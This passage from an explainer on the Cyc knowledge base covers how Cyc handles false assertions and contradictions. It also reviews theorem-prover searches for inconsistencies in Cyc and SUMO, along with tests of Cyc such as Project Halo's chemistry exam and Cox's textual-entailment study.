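For the president's height, the argument for Truman depends on the 1946 date and the argument for Roosevelt on the 1944 date. Each date can be traced to a record of who supplied it, when, and in what context. Cyc can also hold assertions about other assertions, such as that one is less likely than another. Its builders preferred these comparisons to numerical certainties. If the 1946 date comes from a government record and the 1944 date was typed in by a trainee, a preference for expert sources leads Cyc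 to choose Truman.

Such preferences can also favor the wrong argument. Lenat and Marcus list several that people often use: recent arguments over stale ones, short over long, expert over novice, and constructive over nonconstructive. If the trainee typed 1944 last week and the correct date has been in the knowledge base for years, the preference for recent arguments favors the wrong answer, Roosevelt.

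When Cyc has strong arguments for and against a statement and no way to prefer either side, it accepts neither the statement nor its negation. Cycorp calls this "the right course of action". The former intern might call it brittle, since one wrong date has left the system without an answer, but the user can at least see both arguments.

Argumentation thus handles a false assertion when the knowledge base also contains a rival assertion and something marks the rival as better. If 1944 is the only birth date in the knowledge base, there is one argument for Roosevelt and none against, so weighing arguments doesn't expose the error. Several arguments that share the false date don't help either, though the recorded sources at least let someone see that they share a premise.

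### Truth maintenance

Cyc stores many of its conclusions so that it doesn't have to work them out again. In 1995 Lenat wrote that Cyc had inferred and stored millions of assertions beyond the million or so entered by hand. Conclusions drawn from a wrong birth date may therefore remain stored after somebody corrects the date.

Truth maintenance prevents this by recording what each conclusion was derived from. Suppose Cyc has used the 1944 date to conclude that Roosevelt was president when Trump was born, and from that, that the president at the time was 6 feet 2 inches tall and a Democrat. When an ontologist replaces 1944 with 1946, the system follows its records forward from the old date and withdraws all three conclusions. With the new date, it can infer that the president was Truman, who was 5 feet 9 inches tall and also a Democrat. The conclusion that the president was a Democrat is therefore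 restored, but with a different justification.

This is an advantage over a person, who may forget where they learned something and keep believing it after the source has turned out to be wrong. Lenat and Marcus make this comparison and add that people accumulate more of these outdated conclusions as they age. For critical applications, they also want a system to notify its users when it retracts an earlier answer, because somebody may have already acted on it.

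Truth maintenance can remove the conclusions that depend on a false assertion, whether a particular fact or a general rule, but somebody has to identify the assertion first. If nobody notices that the year 1944 is wrong, the records keep linking that date to everything that follows from it.

### A thousand reasoners

A general theorem prover, a program that can in principle find any proof the rules of logic allow, takes far too long to search a knowledge base as large as Cyc's. Cycorp therefore wrote special-purpose reasoners, each for one kind of problem. Cyc had 20 of them by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One solves quadratic equations and another balances chemical equations. A more general one answers questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way. It looks up the answer in a table of locations it worked out ahead of time, instead of going from city to state to country and so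 on.

Cyc's specialized reasoners were built for speed, but each one can also spread an error only to the kind of conclusion it was built to draw. If somebody enters a wrong location, the reasoner for locations will return wrong locations. It can't go on to prove that Truman was nine feet tall, because it doesn't use the rules that such a proof needs.

The general theorem prover remained available as a last resort. In a footnote, Lenat reported that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, and that this had been happening for decades. He and his colleagues had quietly switched it off about ten years before he wrote this, and he said the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

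The special reasoners can still run into contradictions, especially when a search reaches into distant contexts. Cycorp treats a contradiction as a sign to stop reasoning in that direction. The company compares this to living on a round Earth as if it were flat, which works well if you stay nearby. If the engine finds both that Trump was born in 1944 and that he wasn't, it abandons that path and tries another, instead of combining the two statements to prove something about Truman.

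This works only if the program detects that the two statements conflict, so a wrong date that hasn't produced a contradiction won't make the engine stop. Stopping also leaves the wrong date in place, so the engine may run into it again on the next question.

### Copeland's objections

Copeland examined an earlier version of this design in 1997 and found problems at each stage. When Cyc detected a contradiction, it first traced the two conflicting assertions back to their premises and tried to reject one of those premises. To choose, it needed advice from the people who had entered the premises, such as which were least likely to be false and which had known exceptions. Copeland objected that Cyc would often be unable to tell which premise to reject.

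He was right about the logic. Rejecting either of Trump's two birth dates, or the rule that a person has only one, would remove the contradiction. The rule should clearly be kept, but choosing between the dates requires knowledge about their sources. When each side of a conflict rests on a hundred premises, far more statements could be the wrong one. The later practice of recording the source of every assertion provides some of the knowledge needed, but it helps only when the sources differ in quality.

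If Cyc couldn't find the bad premise, it compared the two inferences and rejected the one that did worse on a list of preferences. The list favored short inferences and constructive arguments, which show that something exists by identifying it. Both preferences appear again in Lenat and Marcus's list 26 years later. Their example of a nonconstructive argument is that among 367 people in a building, at least two must share a birthday, which doesn't identify those people. Copeland pointed out that intuitionistic logic, which accepts only constructive arguments, still lets everything follow from a contradiction.

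Copeland spent the most effort on a third preference, for the inference with the stronger "causal flavour". It was meant to solve a well-known puzzle called the Yale shooting problem. An assassin loads a gun while Freda is alive, waits two minutes, and shoots her in the head at point-blank range. By default, a loaded gun stays loaded and a living person stays alive. Both defaults can't hold here, because a living person shot in the head with a loaded gun dies. Either the gun stayed loaded and Freda is dead, or the gun somehow became unloaded and Freda is alive. Each outcome breaks exactly one default, so counting exceptions gives no reason to prefer either.

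Guha's solution was to prefer the version of events with fewer changes that lack a known cause. Cyc had an assertion that being shot with a loaded gun causes death, which covers Freda's change from alive to dead, but it had none covering the gun's change from loaded to unloaded. Copeland replied that Cyc should also have an assertion that removing the bullets from a gun causes it to be unloaded. Once this is added, both changes have a known kind of cause, and Guha's rule no longer selects the version in which Freda dies.

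This is a serious objection to a project that relied on growing its knowledge base, because adding a true, ordinary assertion removes a correct answer. It defeats the preference as Guha formulated it, but it may be possible to repair the preference by asking whether the cause occurs in the story. The assassin fires at Freda, but nobody touches the bullets. Copeland considered the two cases completely symmetrical, since the story doesn't explicitly state that the gun was still loaded when it went off. That seems too strict, because the story includes both the loading and the shot.

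When all the preferences failed, Copeland saw three options for Cyc: shut down and wait for a human, quarantine every assertion involved in the contradiction, or carry on despite it. He thought quarantine could considerably impair the system if many assertions were involved. Cycorp's later policy of accepting neither side is a form of quarantine, and how much it impairs the system depends on what is in dispute. Doubt about Trump's birth date affects a few questions about Trump, while doubt about the rule that people have only one date of birth would affect questions about everybody.

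Copeland most feared the option of carrying on despite a contradiction, because a contradiction allows anything to be proved in three steps. Lenat and Feigenbaum had written that inferring an inconsistency was "only slightly more serious" than reaching a dead end in a search. Lenat's footnote about the theorem prover gives their view some support. The general prover ran out of time on a million queries in a row, but if such short, absurd proofs had been easy to find, it should have found one at least occasionally. However, this evidence comes only from Lenat and covers only questions on which the other reasoners had already failed.

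An example from Lenat and Marcus shows that some of the danger remains. They ask whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The premises include that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, and that people smile when something makes them happy. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and reasons until it reaches a contradiction. Since the premises "are given as True", the assumption must be false, so the person is smiling.

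That last step is safe only if the premises don't already contradict one another. A program can reduce the risk by accepting only contradictions that depend on the assumption. Cyc can list every premise used in an argument, so it has the records such a check would need.

Cyc's builders limited the search for proofs instead of changing the logic, so they kept the rules that Copeland expected a logic without explosion to lose. But in exchange, Lenat wrote in 1995, "We eventually gave up completeness of inference", which means that Cyc will sometimes fail to find a conclusion that follows from its assertions. A user can't easily tell this failure from missing knowledge.

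### Errors that nothing contradicts

If June 14, 1944 is the only birth date for Trump that Cyc can use to answer the question, none of these methods will stop it from answering with Roosevelt's height. The methods need a fact that conflicts with the false date, and a larger knowledge base is more likely to contain one. For example, a record that Trump was 70 at his 2017 inauguration would give Cyc an argument against the 1944 date, which would make him 72.

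Users may also catch a wrong fact, such as "Trump was born in 1944", because Cyc can explain its reasoning in English, step by step. Cycorp lets users who disagree with a step override it in that context by supplying their own knowledge. Errors are harder to catch when the reasoning is longer. In his 2017 column, Lenat wrote of combining facts a few steps deep, but Cycorp writes that deployed applications typically produce chains "hundreds or even thousands of steps long", of which Cyc shows the user a few key steps unless they ask for more. Chains of that length are likely to contain a false premise unless errors are very rare.

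The number of steps somewhat overstates the risk, since balancing an equation can take many steps without adding a doubtful premise. Lenat and Marcus still acknowledge that a very long chain of reasoning can lead to an error when each step is only usually true. They suggest checking a surprising conclusion against a language model, because a deduction with few or no parallels in anything people have written deserves suspicion.

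Cyc misses a mismatch of predicates, such as `dateOfBirth` for `birthDate`, because no two assertions conflict, so there is no argument to weigh and no premise to withdraw. According to Cycorp's glossary, Cyc rejects formulas that are not well formed. This should catch an undefined predicate, but it won't catch two defined predicates that mean the same thing. Cycorp has a partly automatic tool that matches the fields of outside databases to Cyc's terms, but a person still has to check the matches.

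The opposite mistake, using one symbol with two meanings, is harder to find. Davis presumed that nearly all of Cyc's assertions were true, since people had written them by hand, but suspected that those people might not always have used the symbols the same way. One ontologist might use `height` for a person's height when standing, and another for the height listed in an official record, shoes included. Each assertion would be true as its author meant it, but a chain of inference that used both could still reach a false conclusion. Davis thought that only a very careful analysis would detect this.

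## What errors have been found in large hand-built knowledge bases?

A machine can find a false assertion that contradicts another one. Theorem provers that answer questions by looking for a contradiction can also run without a question, searching the knowledge base itself for contradictions. The resulting proof lists the assertions that clash.

Several of these searches used SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology. An ontology is a knowledge base that defines concepts and how they relate. SUMO is hand-written, like Cyc, but much smaller, with about 20,000 concepts and 80,000 assertions, and anyone can download it. Researchers have also searched parts of Cyc.

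### Two death tolls for one attack

In 2006, Horrocks and Voronkov, in *Reasoning Support for Expressive Ontology Languages Using a Theorem Prover*, described running a prover called Vampire on several versions of SUMO and on a related ontology of terrorism with about 18,000 assertions. One contradiction in the terrorism ontology needs only three assertions. Two of them record how many people died in an attack:

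`(victimDeathCount HAMAS-KnifeAttack-25-Jun-92 0)`

`(victimDeathCount HAMAS-KnifeAttack-25-Jun-92 2)`

The third is a rule that a death count equals the number of victims who were dead right after the attack. That number can have only one value, so it follows that 0 = 2. Vampire supports enough arithmetic to detect that this is false.

The same group carried out two knife attacks on one day, one with no deaths and one with two. Whoever entered them seems to have built each name from the group, the weapon and the date, so both attacks got the same name. Each assertion would have looked right to the person who wrote it, and the rule is a reasonable definition of a death count. The mistake is the shared name, and giving each attack its own name would fix it.

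Cyc would weigh the arguments for 0 against the arguments for 2, perhaps choose the more recent entry, and so discard a true fact about one of the attacks.

Vampire found the contradiction in 1.7 seconds but generated more than 60,000 formulas in the process. Horrocks and Voronkov thought that most, if not all, earlier provers would have missed it.

They also printed a contradiction from the July 2004 version of SUMO, which had about 5,000 assertions. It involves a function that makes a list out of its inputs. One assertion classifies the function as taking a variable number of inputs, and another as "total-valued", meaning that it gives a result for every suitable input. Both descriptions fit, but the definition of "total-valued" also requires a fixed number of inputs, and under another rule nothing that takes a variable number can meet that requirement. Whoever wrote the definition was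 probably thinking of functions like subtraction, which always takes two numbers.

Every tested version of SUMO contained contradictions. These may have arisen because people used the same symbol with different meanings, didn't know logic well, or understood the subject differently. Davis suspected that people had also used the same symbol with different meanings in Cyc.

### Thirty-five contradictions in part of Cyc

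Six years later, Weidenbach and Wischnewski, in *Satisfiability Checking and Query Answering for Large Ontologies*, tested a first-order logic translation of Cyc containing 3.3 million clauses, the "or" statements that provers work with. Given enough time, their prover, Spass-Y2, is guaranteed to find any contradiction among clauses of certain simple forms. They therefore kept only the clauses from Cyc's base knowledge that had those forms, about a million in all.

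The theorem prover Spass-Y2 found a contradiction in Cyc within a minute. The researchers repaired it and searched again, stopping after they had found and fixed 35. They called Cyc "highly inconsistent" and dropped it from their other experiments because they doubted that an answer from an inconsistent ontology meant anything. The same prover found only two contradictions in SUMO.

One mistake in a knowledge base can produce many contradictions. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases* (Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues, 2017) reports a search of the 2010 release of SUMO with the prover E. People had believed this release was consistent until a competition between theorem provers showed otherwise, and its maintainers had since corrected it several times. E found 67 different sets of contradictory assertions, all of which included the same faulty definition of the union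 of two classes. The definition used the predicate `instance` where it should have used `member`. With that definition removed, E found no more contradictions. If the mistake was already in the 2010 release, it had gone unnoticed for about seven years.

Schulz and colleagues also found two contradictions in a fragment of OpenCyc, the free version of Cyc. One involved seven assertions, including a pair that confused things that exist in time with geographical subregions. The researchers considered this pair a clear mistake in Cyc itself. The other involved 20 assertions, and its cause was less obvious.

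| Knowledge base | Size of the part searched | Prover | Contradictions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO, 2004 | about 5,000 assertions | Vampire | many, no count | Horrocks and Voronkov |
| Terrorism ontology | about 18,000 assertions | Vampire | many, no count | Horrocks and Voronkov |
| SUMO, about 90% | 82,064 clauses | Spass-Y2 | 2 | Weidenbach and Wischnewski |
| Cyc, base knowledge | 1,033,447 clauses | Spass-Y2 | 35, then stopped | Weidenbach and Wischnewski |
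| SUMO, 2010 release | 55,588 formulas | E | 67 clashing sets, one shared cause | Schulz and colleagues |
| OpenCyc fragment | no figure | E | 2 | Schulz and colleagues |

The sizes are hard to compare because translation can produce many formulas from one assertion. A later translation turned SUMO's 80,000 assertions into about 2.1 million formulas.

### How a contradiction stays hidden

Pease and Schulz report in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory* that SUMO's maintainers still find a few contradictions a year. They also report that SUMO gave accurate results in practice while some of these contradictions were still undiscovered. Pease has long worked on SUMO, so this judgment of its accuracy isn't independent, but the way theorem provers search makes it plausible.

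A prover can't try every combination of assertions in a large knowledge base, so it usually selects assertions that seem relevant. A common method selects the assertions that define the terms in the question, then the assertions that define the terms in those, and so on up to a limit. A question about Truman's height is unlikely to bring in the definition of a cyclone. Even if the selected assertions contain a contradiction, the prover may answer the question or run out of time before finding it.

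The experiment on the 2010 release of SUMO gives an idea of how often this happens. Schulz and colleagues built 48,600 overlapping selections of assertions around different terms and gave E three seconds for each. E found a contradiction in 653 of them, or 1.3 percent, and ran out of time on 85 percent. When they chose the terms at random, E found a contradiction in only 19 of 16,200 selections. These results suggest that a user with a three-second limit could ask hundreds of questions before running into the faulty definition of union, although the selections weren't questions that a user would ask.

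Selection can also expose a contradiction. In the prover competitions, some programs found nothing wrong with a knowledge base as a whole but came across a contradiction once a question narrowed the search. A program can then "prove" anything by explosion, as Copeland feared. Weidenbach and Wischnewski tested Spass-Y2 on 20 competition questions about SUMO. They noted that it could have "proved" every answer this way before they removed the two contradictions, and that a program could easily win the competition by doing so. After they removed the contradictions, Spass-Y2 proved 13 of the 20.

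A proof by explosion is easy to spot because it never uses the prover's starting assumption that the statement being proved is false. Pease and Schulz treat such proofs as a signal to start repairs.

### The United Nations in a cyclone

Pease and Schulz generated 45,387 selections from the full SUMO and ran Vampire on them for more than a day. One selection contained a contradiction that Vampire took 120 steps to prove.

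In outline, the proof starts from the assertion that cyclones are a natural hazard in the Southern Ocean, which implies that at least one cyclone has existed there. A cyclone has an air stream, an air stream is a region, and every region has something physical in it. Another rule was meant to make anything in an air stream a gas. But SUMO classifies the United Nations as a physical thing that can't be a gas, because it is a collection of members.

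There is a gap in this explanation. The assertions show that something is in the air stream, but not that the United Nations is. Pease and Schulz write only that it "could be". The rule about gases, as they print it, suggests what happened:

`(=> (and (instance ?AS AirStream) (located ?AIR ?AS)) (attribute ?AR Gas))`

The "if" part mentions `?AIR`, but the "then" part mentions `?AR`, a different variable. Taken literally, the rule means that if anything is in an air stream, then everything is a gas, including the United Nations.

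The missing letter may be only a misprint in the paper. Pease and Schulz blamed the word `located`, since a bird can be in an air stream without being a gas. They changed it to `part`, and neither E nor Vampire found the contradiction again. But if the letter is also missing in SUMO, the change blocked this proof and left the worse mistake in place.

### How many errors does a search miss?

Schulz and colleagues tested their method on errors they had planted in the Mizar Mathematical Library, a large collection of computer-checked mathematics. In earlier work, provers had run on the library for several weeks without finding a contradiction. The researchers deleted the condition that something must not be empty, or must not be zero, from more than 6,000 statements. People often leave out such conditions by mistake when they write formal mathematics. One altered statement implied that no natural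 number is empty, which is false because set theory represents zero as the empty set.

They ran E on 3,600 selections from the altered library. It found contradictions in 2,312 of them, all caused by eight of the altered statements. A program restored those eight, and E searched again. After 15 rounds and 400 hours of processor time, E had found 53 altered statements, and Vampire then found 29 more. Nearly 3,200 others were still in the selections, so the two provers had found about 2.5 percent of the altered statements they could have found.

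More time would have raised that figure, and some of the altered statements may still have been true. But the experiment shows that a prover can stop finding contradictions while most of the errors remain. Contradictions also tend to be easier to find in mathematics, because its statements are tightly connected.

### Errors without a contradiction

A search for contradictions can't find a false assertion that is consistent with all the others. Álvez, Hermo and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic White-Box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies*, looked for errors in another way. They worked on Adimen-SUMO, their version of SUMO rebuilt for theorem provers, which has 7,420 assertions. They had already tested it with a large set of questions based on WordNet, a database of English words, and found no defects.

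This time, a program used the form of each assertion to generate statements that should not follow from the knowledge base. If a prover proved one of them, something was wrong. The method exposed several defects that the questions had not revealed. One was a rule that any two members of the same brood are siblings. In English, "any two" means two different animals, but in logic X and Y can stand for the same one, so the rule made every chick its own sibling. The researchers added the word "different" to the rule.

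Rigau's lecture slides, *Reasoning*, list other oddities from early experiments with SUMO. The ontology wrongly implied that urine is solid. It also had gaps in coverage, since it did not determine whether animals have lungs and did not rule out a table with lungs.

Machine-written assertions raise the same problem. Voronkov (2006) expected that large groups of people and computer programs would create much larger ontologies, of varying quality. One early example is YAGO, which a program compiled largely from Wikipedia. Weidenbach and Wischnewski tested a version with some added rules, which had 9.9 million clauses, almost ten times as many as their extract from Cyc. Using Spass-Y2, they showed in 16 minutes that it contained no contradiction.

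That doesn't make YAGO more accurate than Cyc. YAGO consists mostly of simple facts, such as people's birthplaces, and has few rules that could bring two facts into conflict. It could list the wrong birthplace for every politician and still pass the test, as long as it listed only one for each. Cyc and SUMO have many more general rules, which let a program draw more conclusions but also produce more contradictions.

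### What the searches leave open about Cyc

None of these studies checked whether a random sample of assertions was true, so none gives an error rate. Weidenbach and Wischnewski found 35 contradictions in 1.03 million clauses, or about one per 30,000, but they stopped early, and their method could only find errors that caused contradictions.

If each contradiction came from one false clause, and the search caught 2.5 percent of the false clauses, as in the Mizar experiment, there would be about 1,400 false clauses, or one in 740. A chain of five premises would then be free of error more than 99 percent of the time, a chain of 100 premises 87 percent, and a chain of 1,000 only 26 percent. The true rate could be much higher or lower, because the two experiments used different methods on very different material.

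Some of the 35 contradictions may also have come from the translation. First-order logic has no defaults, so a translator has to leave out a rule like "birds fly" or turn it into a rule without exceptions. Rigau's slides mention a similar effect in SUMO, where many apparent inconsistencies arose because the translators removed information about types. Weidenbach and Wischnewski don't break down the 35, so their paper doesn't show how many were mistakes by Cyc's ontologists.

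Translating an ontology can also hide errors. Benzmüller and Ziener (2013), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Expressive Ontologies*, warn that a translated ontology may be consistent even if it isn't faithful to the original. The search of Cyc also left out more than two thirds of the translated clauses, including those in the microtheories.

Leaving out the microtheories makes the result more worrying in one respect. Cyc's contexts are supposed to keep conflicting assertions apart, but these contradictions were in its base knowledge. If the base knowledge is the general assertions that other contexts inherit, as the name suggests, contexts would give little protection against any contradictions really in Cyc. Finding out whether there are any would require searching the full knowledge base with its contexts and defaults in place, and Cycorp has never opened full Cyc to such a check.

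## How did Cyc perform when it was tested?

A theorem prover can show that two of Cyc's assertions conflict, but not whether Cyc gives good answers. Testing that requires asking Cyc questions and tracing its failures to their causes. The knowledge base may lack an assertion or contain a false one, or the question may be impossible to express in Cyc's terms. Even if all the necessary assertions are present and correct, the inference engine may be too slow to combine them or have no method for doing so. Of these causes, only a false assertion fits the former intern's complaint about facts that are slightly off.

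### Vaughan Pratt's visit

In 1994, ten years into the project, the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt questioned Cyc in a short session. Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) calls him one of the few independent experts to have done so. The programmer Hal Finney summarized Pratt's report on the visit in a mailing-list post, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Finney, 2001).

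Whitten (1996) reported in *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* that Cyc had about 400,000 "significant" assertions in the mid-1990s. Lenat's figure for 1995 was a million, presumably because he counted differently. Cyc's pilot applications at the time searched and combined databases, retrieved pictures by their captions, and processed English. Finney gathered from Pratt's report that Cyc was good at cross-checking databases and finding inconsistencies, as long as its concepts covered the subject.

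Cyc's general knowledge was patchy. It had an assertion that bread is food, but it couldn't rule out bread being a drink, because nobody had entered that food and drink normally exclude each other. It could rank the planets by size but had no figure for any planet's size. It had an assertion that the Earth has an atmosphere, but none that the sky is blue.

Cyc could not infer that people can die without food because it lacked a connecting assertion. It had one assertion that lack of food causes hunger and another that people can die of starvation, but none that connected hunger with starvation. Years later, Pratt complained to Stanford Magazine that Cyc could give the usual serving size of soup but could not say that people die without food.

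All of these failures are gaps in coverage. Finney's summary mentions no false assertions, and one general rule about food and drink would have settled the question about bread and thousands like it. But somebody would have to write that rule carefully, because soup and milk are arguably both food and drink, and a rule without exceptions would introduce errors.

Pratt had also brought a long list of questions that he never got to ask. The student paper *CYC: Building HAL* (Stoffer, 2000) quotes some of them. One gives the difference in height between Tom and Dick and between Dick and Harry, and asks for the difference between Tom and Harry. Another asks whether Tom could be taller than himself. Finney wrote that the questions were obviously far beyond what anyone could expect of Cyc, and Pratt concluded that he had expected too much. Since the questions went unasked, they provide no evidence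 of how well Cyc could reason.

By 2001 the knowledge base had grown to 1.4 million assertions, about three times its size when Pratt saw it. Finney doubted this would have changed Pratt's impression much, because Cyc had covered less than a third of what Lenat's optimistic reports had led Pratt to expect. Pratt thought the project should have worked on reasoning instead of accumulating facts. His starvation example doesn't support him very well, since the reasoning it needs is trivial and Cyc lacked only an assertion.

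### The Pentagon's competition

From 1996 to 2000, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a program called High-Performance Knowledge Bases. DARPA wanted to show that people could quickly build knowledge bases of more than 100,000 assertions and use them to answer questions. The evaluation was also meant to show that such systems would still work at a realistic size, unlike many early ones.

Cyc apparently did well in a test in July 1998. According to a newspaper article that Finney quoted, Cyc and a dozen other AI systems each received 300 pages of difficult data, then complicated questions about strategy. Cycorp said that Cyc scored higher than all the others combined. Stanford Magazine wrote that Cyc had easily won.

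*A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004) mentions only two systems built for the DARPA program, which is hard to reconcile with the number of competitors. The contractors may have combined their programs into two larger ones. If so, a score would measure a whole team's system and not Cyc alone. Neither the newspaper nor the magazine gives the scores, so Cycorp's claim is weak evidence of how far ahead Cyc was.

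Even a clear win would be consistent with what Pratt saw. As Finney pointed out, the teams entered the material first and then answered questions about it, a process Cyc's staff had practiced for years. Supplying the material removed most of the coverage problem, but left open what Cyc could do with everyday knowledge that nobody had entered for the occasion.

### A chemistry exam

Project Halo was a more revealing test because its organizers published the scores and analyzed the failures. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company Vulcan wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions about much of science. For a six-month pilot, it hired three teams to encode the same 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. The teams came from Cycorp, the company Ontoprise, and the research institute SRI International, which worked with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin.

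The teams had four months before Vulcan locked their systems on its own servers and released 100 new questions, modeled on the Advanced Placement exams that American high school students take for college credit. The teams then had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations neither added nor left out information. Three chemistry professors graded 168 answers and parts of answers, once for correctness and once for the explanation.

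| Team | Correctness | Explanation | Time for the exam | Time after later improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% | 5 hours | 30 to 38 minutes |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% | 2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% | over 12 hours | about 27 hours |

SRI's score would earn a student a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, slightly above the human average of 2.82. Barker and colleagues caution that the comparison is approximate, since the systems were tested on only part of the syllabus. Vulcan had made the test difficult in order to expose weaknesses, and all three systems did better than it expected.

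Cycorp lost much of its ground on the 50 multiple-choice questions, where it got slightly over half right and the other two teams got about 70 percent. Its program first tried to prove one of the five options. If that failed, it tried to disprove options, and it sometimes ended up with more than one left, for which the graders gave no credit. The exam had no penalty for wrong answers, so guessing could only have helped, and a guess between two remaining options would be right about half the time. The system scored zero on these questions because its builders had given it no way to use its partial knowledge.

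Cycorp's program was also slow. It leaked memory and crashed the server during the exam. Vulcan's staff restarted it and let it run until the time limit. The improved version took 27 hours, while the other teams' improved versions finished within 40 minutes.

The exam was also a small test of the idea behind Cyc. Lenat had argued in 1985 that a program could fall back on general knowledge when its specialist knowledge ran out. Vulcan designed the last 25 questions to go somewhat beyond the syllabus and draw a little on common sense. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of the others, combining the free OpenCyc with 8,000 concepts from full Cyc and 1,000 new ones. Yet SRI clearly did best on these questions, and Cycorp could not show that the extra knowledge had helped.

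This is weak evidence against Lenat's hypothesis. Chemistry exams require little knowledge of daily life, and the Cycorp team may not have managed to connect its chemistry knowledge to the rest of Cyc in four months. SRI also had four chemists on its team, while Cycorp relied on its own knowledge engineers.

### Where the lost points went

After the exam, the teams tried to assign every lost point to a cause. They used a scheme that *Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems* (Friedland, Allen and colleagues, 2004) describes as a common way to compare failures across systems. They found that the scheme needed finer and more precise categories, because it didn't always clearly separate one kind of failure from another.

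The analysis found that all three systems lost some points because their builders had entered something incorrect, overlooked an assumption, or described the chemistry at the wrong level of detail. Some of the systems also had large gaps in their knowledge, for example about net ionic equations, which leave out the ions that take no part in a reaction.

Barker and colleagues give one plainly false assertion from SRI's winning system. Its knowledge engineers, who weren't chemists, had entered that only cations (positively charged ions) can be Lewis acids. A Lewis acid is anything that accepts a pair of electrons, and some neutral molecules do, such as boron trifluoride. This is the kind of error the former intern described. It could lose SRI points on questions about Lewis acids, but it did not stop the program from balancing equations or calculating concentrations.

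The SRI team also assumed that any question asking for an ionic equation must be about chemicals in solution, but the exam included one about a chemical heated to 300 °C. The assumption can be called a false rule or a true rule that lacks an exception, like the 1985 rule about patients who say yes. Either way, the program could not detect that the question fell outside the conditions its builders had imagined.

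All three systems failed badly on five questions. One of them comes close to the charge of brittleness. It asks for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and then asks whether the result is acceptable. The usual shortcut for weak acids estimates the concentration of hydrogen ions, written [H⁺], from the acid's equilibrium constant *K*ₐ and its concentration *C*:

[H⁺] ≈ √(*K*ₐ × *C*) = √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 1 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

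This corresponds to a pH of about 7.4, which is alkaline, but adding an acid to pure water can't make it alkaline. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that come from the water itself. They usually don't matter, but here they outnumber the shortcut's estimate almost three to one. Including them gives a pH just under 7.

The shortcut's answer is off by less than half a point of pH, but that is enough to make an acid come out as a base. A good student would see that this is absurd and look for the faulty assumption, but a program that only applies the formula would not. The project's researchers attributed this failure to the systems' inability to reason about their own methods. The UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* likewise names the inability to solve a problem and then reflect on the solution as one of the most intriguing shortcomings.

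Other failures came from missing methods of reasoning. One of the five questions was about the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of HNO₃. The first is the number of oxygen atoms in one molecule, and the second is the number of molecules. SRI's knowledge base had separate concepts for the two, but the program could not compare concepts and state how they differ. The team could sometimes have worked around this by rewriting the question, but that might have broken the rule that translations must be faithful to the English.

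Only Ontoprise checked whether its results depended on exactly how a question was translated. It got similar answers from different translations of two questions, which is mildly reassuring, but two questions are far too few to show that the system was robust.

### Twenty pairs of sentences

Halo used a small part of Cyc on a subject its builders had just entered into it. The year after the Halo results appeared, Cox, a Stanford researcher, examined how well ResearchCyc, the version licensed to researchers, covered ordinary English. In *Assessing the Utility of ResearchCyc in Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), Cox asked whether it could help a program decide if one sentence follows from another.

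He chose 20 pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, but which Stanford's program had marked as not following. Each seemed to need only a small piece of common sense or vocabulary, and he checked whether ResearchCyc could supply it. For instance, a sentence about the "Atlanta Brave pitcher Tom Glavine" implies that Glavine plays for the Atlanta Braves. ResearchCyc had no baseball teams, and its only "pitcher" was the kind that holds water.

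ResearchCyc was of some use in two of the 20 cases. It connected "EU" with the European Union and had a path from treating patients to assisting them. In the other 18, the obstacle Cox describes is something missing, often a word or a sense of a word. "Ignore" had no entry that a program could use, "Oscar" and "Academy Award" were both absent, and "appoint" covered only the appointment of ambassadors.

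In a few cases, ResearchCyc had suitable concepts for both sentences but no link between them. It classified both kidnapping someone and holding hostages as crimes, but had nothing more specific to relate the two. Pratt had found the same kind of gap between hunger and starvation eleven years earlier.

A missing translation can also produce a wrong interpretation. One pair concerns John Hinckley's attempt to kill Ronald Reagan. ResearchCyc listed firing a weapon as one sense of "shoot", but its only detailed translation of the verb was for recording images. A program that relied on this translation would conclude that Hinckley had photographed the president.

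The entry for "financial services" is perhaps the closest of the 20 to a wrong assertion. ResearchCyc treated the term as a kind of company rather than an activity, which doesn't fit a sentence about the Mexican economy but might fit others.

Cox's test was much better suited to finding gaps than errors. He chose only pairs in which the right answer was yes, so a false assertion that caused too many yes answers would have gone unnoticed. Another program had already failed on these pairs, so the score of two out of 20 is a poor estimate of how ResearchCyc would do on ordinary text. He also didn't use Cyc's own tools for processing English, because his group couldn't get them to work in early releases.

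### What customers used Cyc for

Companies and government agencies kept paying for Cyc, so it must have been useful to somebody. A former employee who answered questions about Cycorp online wrote that the big successes came in narrow fields with a lot of data and many simple inferences to draw. For example, if Alice and Bob were on teams at different companies while those teams were working together, they have probably met. Finding every such connection among a large number of people would take weeks by hand, but Cyc could do it in seconds.

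MIT Technology Review's 2016 article gives a similar example from a possible case of insider trading. Lucid, a company set up to sell Cyc, said the system had used an organizational chart to work out that two people had been desk neighbors some years before, and had inferred that they knew each other.

Jobs like these avoid most of the difficulties that showed up in the tests. The customer's data supply the facts, so coverage is good within the field. The chains of reasoning are short, so few premises can be wrong. The conclusions are leads for a person to check. If an outdated seating chart wrongly suggests that two people have met, an investigator wastes time on that lead, but the other leads are unaffected.

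At the Cleveland Clinic, Lucid worked on finding patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window". A pericardial window is an operation to drain fluid from around the heart. The system was supposed to return the right patients and explain why it had selected each one. To prepare it, Lucid's staff interviewed specialists, read medical documents and added what they learned to Cyc.

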